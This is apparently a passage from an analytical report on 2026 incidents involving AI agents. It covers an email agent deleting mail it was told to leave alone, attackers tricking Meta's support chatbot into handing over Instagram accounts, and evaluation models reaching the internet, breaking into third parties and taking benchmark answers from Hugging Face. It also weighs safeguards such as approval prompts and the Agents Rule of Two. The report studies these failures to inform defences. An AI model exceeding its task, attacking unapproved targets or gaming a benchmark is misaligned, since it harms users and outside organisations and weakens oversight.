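*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that an agent can stay within its permissions and still exceed the scope of its task. Both agents seem to have done this. The mail account accepted OpenClaw's commands, and the forum accepted the in-house agent's post.

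### Where the comparison breaks down

In February, the agent caused harm by deleting email without approval. Even if it had picked only worthless newsletters, it would have removed mail that Yue had told it to leave alone. In March, a correct answer posted without approval would probably have harmed nobody, and the wrong one caused harm only after an employee followed it.

In the Guardian report *Meta AI agent's instruction causes large sensitive data leak to employees*, Down (2026) wrote that the agent "instructed" an engineer to take the actions that exposed the data. "Instructed" makes the agent sound like a supervisor, although the engineer was free to ignore its advice.

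Yue attributes the February deletion to compaction, but nothing public ties compaction to the March incident. Down comes closest to suggesting a link, writing that agents carry instructions in context windows, that these lapse and lead to error, and that this may explain the incident at Meta. O'Reilly's main point about agents, though, was that they never had the relevant knowledge, which is a different problem from losing an instruction. No report of the March incident mentions an instruction that the agent could have lost.

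Yue could also watch her agent work, and she objected within a minute of asking what it was doing. An exposure like the one in March is harder to notice because the data looks the same to the people who normally use it. The problem can last until someone checks the permissions or comes across data they should not see.

The incidents also put different people at risk. Yue had chosen to run OpenClaw on her own mail, whereas some of the data exposed in March concerned Meta's users, who had no say in whether its engineers used agents.

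### How carefully people approve actions

Enforced approval is the obvious remedy for what the two incidents had in common, but it works only if people read and understand the requests, and recent data suggest that they often don't.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 percent of its permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so that figure alone proves little. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers through a research firm. Partway through each tester's coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

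Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with "auto mode", in which a separate classifier checks each action. The classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic has an interest in that comparison, and the testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. Yue would probably have looked harder at a request to trash her own mail.

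People did better in an experiment by Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, which begins with Yue's case. It had 113 participants from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 40 percent of these unrequested ones:

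| Unrequested action | Share who approved |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% |
| Read private messages | 35% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% |

The difference between the two experiments probably comes partly from the prompts. Yan described every action in plain language, and more than a third were actions to refuse. Anthropic's testers had to spot a single dangerous command among routine ones.

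Unclear prompts also cause trouble outside experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. Some reports fit both descriptions. Wang, Li and Tian, in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), argue that a bare "Allow this action?" leaves users essentially guessing.

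People may pay more attention when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 percent of individual permission prompts. Some of those plans were probably rejected because the user preferred a different approach to the code, so the gap overstates how much better people are at catching danger in a plan.

Rules set in advance did not solve the problem either. Another 35 of Yan's participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. For deletion, 29 of them chose "ask", which is roughly what Yue wanted from OpenClaw. When the assistant then asked those 29 about deleting the timesheet, 17 agreed, although the user had not requested the deletion.

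*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) found that users of commercial agents often had to choose between approving actions repeatedly and relying on an automated reviewer over which they had little or no control.

### Testing the safeguards

The table lists the estimated effects that seven safeguards would have had. The March entries are less certain because Meta has not said what the employee changed.

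| Safeguard | February deletion | March exposure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced approval | Very probably prevented | Possibly prevented | Interruptions, then fatigue |
| Read-only or draft-only access | Prevented | Possibly prevented | The user does the last step |
| Working remote stop command | Shortened | Unchanged | Occasional accidental stops |
| Limit on bulk actions | Reduced | Unchanged | Slower large jobs |
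| Recoverable deletion | Easier to repair | Unchanged | Unwanted data stays longer |
| Narrower access rights | Prevented, if they excluded removing mail | Prevented or reduced | Setup work and slower repairs |
| Second reviewer for permission changes | Unchanged | Possibly prevented | Delay |

**Enforced approval.** Yue was following the chat, so she would almost certainly have refused a request to trash her mail, especially if it showed the agent's comment about a "nuclear option". Approval is harder to make work in everyday use. Yan's participants spent 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. At that rate, approving the removal of 300 emails one by one would take 40 minutes, saving Yue little or no time over cleaning up the inbox herself. A practical check would show her the whole list once and then let the agent remove only those messages. The software would have to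 enforce the list, since the action a user approves can differ from the one that runs.

An approval step would have been less likely to help with the March post. Yan's participants were warier of the public post than of any other unrequested action, but an answer to a colleague's question is closer to the call to the airport, because it looks helpful. The engineer would also have been judging the text of the reply, when the danger lay in what would happen once someone followed it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of agent approval, because the action itself may not contain the information needed to judge it. An approval prompt for the reply would not have shown which data the advice would expose.

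Read-only access would have suited Yue's request best, because the agent could not have trashed anything even after losing her instruction. The mail service would have had to enforce the restriction. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for other ways to proceed after a user denies a request, and a block inside OpenClaw might not have covered other programs on the Mac mini. After seeing the list, Yue would have had to remove the mail herself or grant the agent wider access.

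With draft-only access, the in-house agent would have left its reply for the engineer to post. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer with a similar arrangement. He lets Claude Code run without permission prompts for all his own coding, but when it reviews another team's code on his behalf, he checks each review himself. Checking takes little time because most of an agent's steps never reach a colleague. It would have given the Meta engineer a chance to catch the mistake, though the engineer might still have missed it.

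A working remote stop command could have ended Yue's run at 6:01, when she gave her first order. Instead, she was still trying to stop it at 6:03 and then had to get to the computer. It is unknown how many emails the earlier stop would have saved. A stop command would not have helped in the March incident, because the agent had already posted its advice when an employee followed it. Such a command is easy to provide, but someone has to be watching the agent to use it, which people use agents partly to avoid.

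**Limits on bulk actions.** If OpenClaw had been able to remove only 20 emails without a new approval, the February deletion would have stopped at 20. The software would have to count removals across the whole run, because an agent working in a loop can stay under a limit on each command. With a cap that low, however, clearing 5,000 old messages would take 250 approvals, and users would probably stop reading them.

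Automated review can catch some mass actions without a fixed cap. Anthropic says auto mode stopped Claude from killing processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of programs running on shared servers) and from deleting resources that active training jobs were using. Meta also has reason to limit mass actions. InternetUA's *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters investigation, reports that internal Meta documents described large-scale destructive actions by agents that a human would be unlikely to take. But the March incident involved a single forum post, so a limit on bulk actions would have made no difference.

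**Recoverable deletion.** Gmail's trash already let Yue restore deleted mail for 30 days. Denying the agent permission to empty the trash would preserve that protection, though unwanted mail would stay a little longer. For reversible actions, Yan also suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. A ten-minute delay would probably have given Yue time to reach the Mac mini before any mail moved. A delay on the forum post might also have let the engineer withdraw it, but only if the engineer had noticed it. Neither measure helps once an unauthorized person has read a file.

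**Narrower access rights.** Nseir, the consultant who criticized Meta's risk assessment, told Down that nobody would give a junior intern access to all of a company's most critical HR data. The comparison fits an agent that opens sensitive files itself, but in March the relevant access belonged to the employee who followed the agent's advice and the engineers who could then see the data. No report describes the exposed data as HR data.

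Narrower permissions could still have helped at several points. An agent without permission to post could not have published the advice, and an employee without permission to open the data to others could not have exposed it alone. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential does not establish which actions are authorized. In practice, this means matching permissions to the task, so that an agent asked for analysis can read but not post. Someone has to define and update those permissions, and an engineer who lacks one during an outage has to wait for it.

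Agents can also set up access that is too broad. In one of Anthropic's internal examples, a user asked Claude to arrange read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. Advice to grant overly broad access could cause an exposure like the one in March, though there is no evidence that Meta's agent made this mistake.

**A second reviewer for permission changes** would not have helped Yue, who was working alone on her own account. It might have prevented the March exposure if the employee's action was a permission change. The reviewer would need a plain description of who would gain access to which data, since a line of configuration is as easy to approve without thinking as a shell command. Requiring review only for changes that give more people access to sensitive data would keep the number of requests low. Anthropic argues against routine prompts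 but still recommends that people personally review an agent's high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta had published its own guidance on when an agent needs supervision on October 31, 2025, almost four months before Yue's post. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) advises developers to give an agent no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
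- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state (alter something in a system) or communicate externally.

The rule is meant to limit the damage from prompt injection. An attacker who wants to steal private mail, for example, needs a way to get instructions to the agent (A), something worth stealing (B) and a way to send it out (C). The attack fails if any one of these is missing. If a task needs all three, Meta says the agent should not operate autonomously and needs at least human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

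Yue's agent had all three properties. Her inbox could contain mail from strangers, the mail was private, and trashing it changed the state of the account. The rule would therefore have required supervision, and Yue's written instruction was not reliable enough to count as supervision. She could also have removed property C by giving the agent read-only access.

Meta's main example is an inbox assistant called Email-Bot. The example removes property C by letting the agent send new mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. That would prevent the theft of mail, but the example does not mention trashing mail, so a developer who copied it too literally could still have allowed the February deletion. The rule itself is worded more broadly and covers both theft and trashing.

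The in-house agent probably satisfied the rule in March. It had property C because it posted on the forum, and it may well have had property B, access to sensitive systems. Property A is doubtful. In another of Meta's examples, an internal coding agent can change live systems without approval for each step, provided that developers filter its inputs by author. A question from an employee on a staff forum would probably pass such a filter. If the agent had also read outside web pages in the same session, it would have had all three properties, and the rule would have required supervision of the post.

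The rule would not have covered the employee's change in either case, because it applies to agents. No report mentions prompt injection in either incident. The rule would have helped in February because an approval check that stops a hijacked agent also stops one that has lost its instructions.

Meta warned that following the rule was not enough to protect against agent mistakes, hallucinations or excessive privileges, and that a user might blindly confirm a warning. It is not public whether Meta applied the rule to the in-house agent, but the agent could have followed it fully and still posted the wrong advice.

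## Later incidents with Meta's AI systems

Two larger failures later in 2026 are better evidence of a pattern at Meta than the inbox deletion and the March data exposure, because both involved Meta's own AI systems and affected people outside the company. The two earlier incidents are too few to show a pattern, particularly as the inbox deletion happened on Yue's own computer.

### The Instagram takeovers

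Over the last weekend of May, hackers put pro-Iranian images and messages on the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force, according to Krebs on Security (2026). 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* also named the cosmetics chain Sephora as a victim. The hackers said they had simply asked Meta's AI support chatbot to change the email address on each account. Meta confirmed the attack on the Obama account but disputed that the hackers had used this method there, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

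Meta had designed the chatbot to take action as well as answer questions, whereas Yue had asked OpenClaw only for suggestions. Meta (2026) launched the support assistant in March, the month of the data exposure, and promised to resolve account problems "from start to finish". Meta's *Customer support* page advertised "Solutions, not just suggestions". The assistant could reset passwords and change profile settings, and Meta had begun offering it to some people in the US and Canada who could not log in.

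In the attack, a hacker first disguised his location to appear near the account's owner. He then asked the assistant to link a new email address to the account. The assistant sent a code to that address, and the hacker used it to set a new password, although the code confirmed only that he had access to the new address.

The best figures come from Meta's filings in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), which list 20,225 people affected in total and date the breach to April 17 and its discovery to May 31. Hackers apparently had about six weeks before Meta noticed. Instructions for the attack began spreading on Telegram the day Meta discovered the breach, so the publicity may have alerted the company.

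*In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) cites internal Meta documents that put the number of affected accounts at roughly 34,000, of which hackers breached 20,000. The hackers also took over and changed more than 3,500 usernames. Short usernames can sell for thousands of dollars.

The hackers may have reset the passwords of the other 14,000 accounts but failed to get into them. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that a new password gave access only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Meta called its Nebraska count of 37 users an upper bound because some owners may have reset their own passwords through the tool. The national figure is probably an upper bound for the same reason.

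### Meta's explanation and fix

Meta wrote in the notice that the support tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". It blamed a bug in "a separate code path", which meant the system did not properly check that the email address matched the one on the account. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone likewise told the New York Times that the failure "wasn't due to the AI agent itself".

By contrast, the AI-written summary in the OECD's *Hackers Exploit Meta AI Chatbot to Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026) describes hackers "tricking" the chatbot, and the record treats the case as a malfunction of the AI system. Meta's account is more specific and comes from people who could examine the code, but Meta has an interest in clearing its product.

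Meta disabled the tool on the day it discovered the attacks, canceled the outstanding reset links, and made the owners of affected accounts prove their identity. It promised to repair the email check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems. According to internal documents that Isaac and Tan quote, Meta at first decided to "leave all products on" and pause only one experiment, a chat for people who had forgotten their Instagram password.

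The first fix may have been incomplete. Stone said the problem was solved on Monday, June 1, but The Next Web reported that more users lost their accounts on Tuesday. Jane Manchun Wong, a researcher known for examining the code of popular apps, told followers that someone had taken a second account from her despite two-factor authentication, according to Android Authority. The hackers said their method failed against accounts with that protection, so whoever took Wong's account may have used a different method.

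### Schneier's argument

In a June 4 blog post, *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote that Meta had probably blocked this tactic but that many others existed and "they cannot be blocked as a class". He concluded that chatbots built on language models were not trustworthy enough to handle account recovery.

Schneier did not give his reasoning, but one of his readers explained that a filter protecting a chatbot has to recognize every form of a trick, including forms nobody has used yet, because an attacker can keep rephrasing a request until one version gets through. Meta acknowledged a related weakness in its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, writing that its Muse Spark model, "like many peer models", is susceptible to prompt injection when it runs as an agent.

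The argument is strong if the chatbot decides who owns an account, but much weaker if other software does. Another reader of Schneier's blog proposed that the reset system should send links only to addresses already on the account, so that a hacker who fooled the chatbot would still receive no link. In its notice the next day, Meta described much the same check as something the system should have had all along.

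However, that check would block people who need help because they have lost access to their old email. If Meta lets them add a new address, it needs another way to establish who they are, and if the chatbot makes that judgment, Schneier's objection applies again. Meta could send such cases to a person, but hackers trick human support staff too, as Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, pointed out to Krebs on Security. The Next Web was therefore too confident in stating that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity.

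### How the takeovers differ from the earlier incidents

In the February and March incidents, an agent did something its user had not approved. The support assistant did what the person in the chat requested, but that person had no right to the account. The takeovers are therefore a much better example of a "confused deputy" than either earlier incident VentureBeat applied the term to.

The Instagram takeovers resemble the March exposure more than the February deletion. In both cases, people gained access to data that Meta's systems should have kept from them, and Meta argued that the AI was not to blame. But the March exposure gave Meta's own engineers access for about two hours, while the Instagram attackers were criminals who had six weeks and put stolen usernames up for sale.

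Meta's Agents Rule of Two should also have applied to the support tool, because anyone could type into the chat, the tool handled private accounts, and it could start a password change. Under the rule, a tool with all three properties needs human approval or another reliable check. A working comparison of email addresses could have been that check. Following the rule would therefore have led to the right safeguard, but only careful testing would have revealed that it was broken.

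### The August evaluation breach

On August 5, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another organization's systems during a cybersecurity test. CBS News reported this late that evening in *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*, although some reports dated the disclosure to the following day.

Irregular, a security company that Meta had hired, was running the test. Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator who wrote to Zuckerberg about the case, described the test as a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the participant must break into a practice system and find hidden data. The model should have had no internet connection. Meta said that a "misconfiguration" by Irregular had given it one, and that the model then exploited a security vulnerability in a third party's service.

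The Information identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had altered the victim's internal systems, according to TechSpot's *Meta becomes the third AI giant in two weeks* (2026). Meta's published statement refers only to "one of our models" and does not name the victim. The senator's letter presents the model's name as part of Meta's disclosure, but her sources were news reports. The AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* page describes the model's role in the incident only as reported.

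Yue has worked on the safety of this family of models. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, dated June 3, 2026, lists her as one of two contacts, so she was still at Meta more than three months after she lost her emails. No public source connects her to Irregular's test.

A Meta spokesperson told Maundrill (2026), in *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*, that the company had learned of the breach from Irregular and would publish "a full retrospective" once it had the facts. That retrospective does not appear to be public yet, so basic details are missing, including how long the model had access and what it changed.

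*Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, was surprised the companies had not monitored such tests in real time. Her criticism is reasonable. Yue was able to stop her agent because she happened to be watching it, and a model told to practice hacking should be watched at least as closely as one sorting email.

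### Similar breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic

Meta was the third large AI developer to disclose such a breach in about two weeks. TechSpot and ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) describe the others:

| Developer | Model | How it reached the internet | Known victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model | Found a flaw in an isolated test environment | Hugging Face, plus accounts on four other services |
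| Anthropic | Claude models | A connection left open in a test with Irregular | Three organizations |
| Meta | Reportedly Muse Spark 1.1 | A connection left open in a test with Irregular | One unnamed organization |

OpenAI's case was the most serious in one respect, because its models escaped a closed environment. They broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, to find the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark. Meta's model did not have to escape, because the connection was already open.

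An Irregular spokesperson said Meta's incident was "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. On August 4, OpenAI also reported that a misconfigured Irregular test had let its models reach the public internet. Because one testing company's mistake affected three developers, the August breach is weaker evidence about Meta than it first appears, though Meta chose the tester and was responsible for checking that the test was safe.

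The senator's letter called the incidents "an alarming pattern of malicious behavior", but "malicious" goes too far. Anthropic concluded that its models had been trying to complete their assigned tasks, and Javvad Malik of the security company KnowBe4 told Maundrill's readers that people had given the AI its tools, objective and internet access. Still, a model without bad intentions can harm a company that never agreed to take part in a test.

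In the August breach, as in the February deletion, the model itself took the harmful step, whereas in March an employee did. Yue's agent was supposed to leave her mail alone, but Irregular had told the model to attack something, and it attacked the wrong target. The August breach also resembles the Instagram takeovers, since in both a barrier outside the model failed. That barrier was a check on email addresses in a public product in the takeovers, and the isolation of a test in August.

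Meta wrote in its report on the original Muse Spark that the model helped with harmful hacking requests less often than its peers. Such tests measure how a model responds to people who want to do damage, not whether it stays within bounds during a legitimate exercise, so the model family's safety scores do not establish what went wrong.

Apollo Research, an outside testing group, also found that Muse Spark showed signs of recognizing tests more often than any other model the group had examined. A model that treats its surroundings as a test might mistake a real company for part of the test. This could explain the August incident, but there is no public evidence for it.

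### The October vulnerability and Meta's changes

In October, *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reported that a flaw could have let a user of Meta's Muse reach sensitive internal databases. A VM escape is a way out of a virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated in software, and into the systems around it. Meta fixed the flaw just before launch, so this was a near miss rather than another breach.

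In June, Meta announced repairs to particular systems, such as the email check, rather than new general rules for agents. In her August letter, Blunt Rochester asked what technical and governance changes Meta was making and when, and who could approve running a model with fewer restrictions on hacking. She requested answers by September 7. Those answers would show more about Meta's internal rules than its short public statements do.

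Meta kept expanding its use of agents. In early June, days after the Instagram takeovers, it introduced an agent for businesses that can book appointments and complete transactions. It launched its first coding agent, Muse Code, on the day it disclosed the August breach. Both products must have been in development for some time, so the launches don't prove that Meta ignored the incidents. But more agents with more powers create more chances for something to go wrong, even if each agent becomes safer.

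### Is Meta unusual?

Meta had at least three publicly known security failures involving its AI systems between March and August 2026. That is a poor record, but it doesn't show that Meta is worse than its competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic had breaches like the one in August, and Amazon had outages after engineers relied on AI tools. The Instagram takeovers are the strongest evidence against Meta in particular, because the company gave a public chatbot a sensitive power and overlooked a broken check for six weeks.

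A fair comparison would divide the number of incidents by the number of opportunities for one. Anthropic came closest to providing this rate, having found three incidents in 141,006 evaluation runs, or about one in 47,000. Meta has reported one incident but not its number of runs. Its rate would be almost five times Anthropic's if it made 10,000 runs, and about a tenth of Anthropic's if it made 500,000.

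Even if the number of runs were known, a single incident would give only a rough estimate of the rate. When one event is observed, the standard 95 percent confidence interval for the expected number is about 0.03 to 5.6. That calculation also assumes that incidents are independent, which is doubtful given the shared fault at Irregular. Most of Anthropic's runs may not have used the faulty environment. If only 1,000 did, three breaches would be a far higher rate among those runs than across all of them.

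Ordinary agents are even harder to compare because nobody outside Meta knows how many forum answers its in-house agents post or how many passwords its support tool resets correctly. It is also unclear what to count as an incident. The Instagram takeovers could count as one software fault, one hacking campaign, or more than 20,000 breached accounts.

Incidents also become public for reasons that have little to do with how often they happen, so a company can look worse than one whose failures stay hidden. The March exposure came out because a reporter saw internal documents. The Instagram hackers posted their method online and defaced famous accounts. Anthropic found its three breaches by searching its own records after OpenAI's disclosure, and a company that searched less carefully might have reported none.

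The OECD's monitor again combined unrelated events, so counting database entries would not help either. *Meta Fined for AI-Driven Harm to Children and AI Model Security Breach* (OECD, 2026) covers both the August breach and a New Mexico court order about children's mental health.

Meta's answers to Blunt Rochester's questions could provide some of the missing evidence. She asked whether any Meta model had previously gained unauthorized access to the internet or to outside systems and, if so, why Meta had not disclosed it. She also asked how likely similar behavior was under normal safeguards. But she did not ask how many evaluations Meta had run, and without that number, the rate of incidents could not be calculated even from a complete list.
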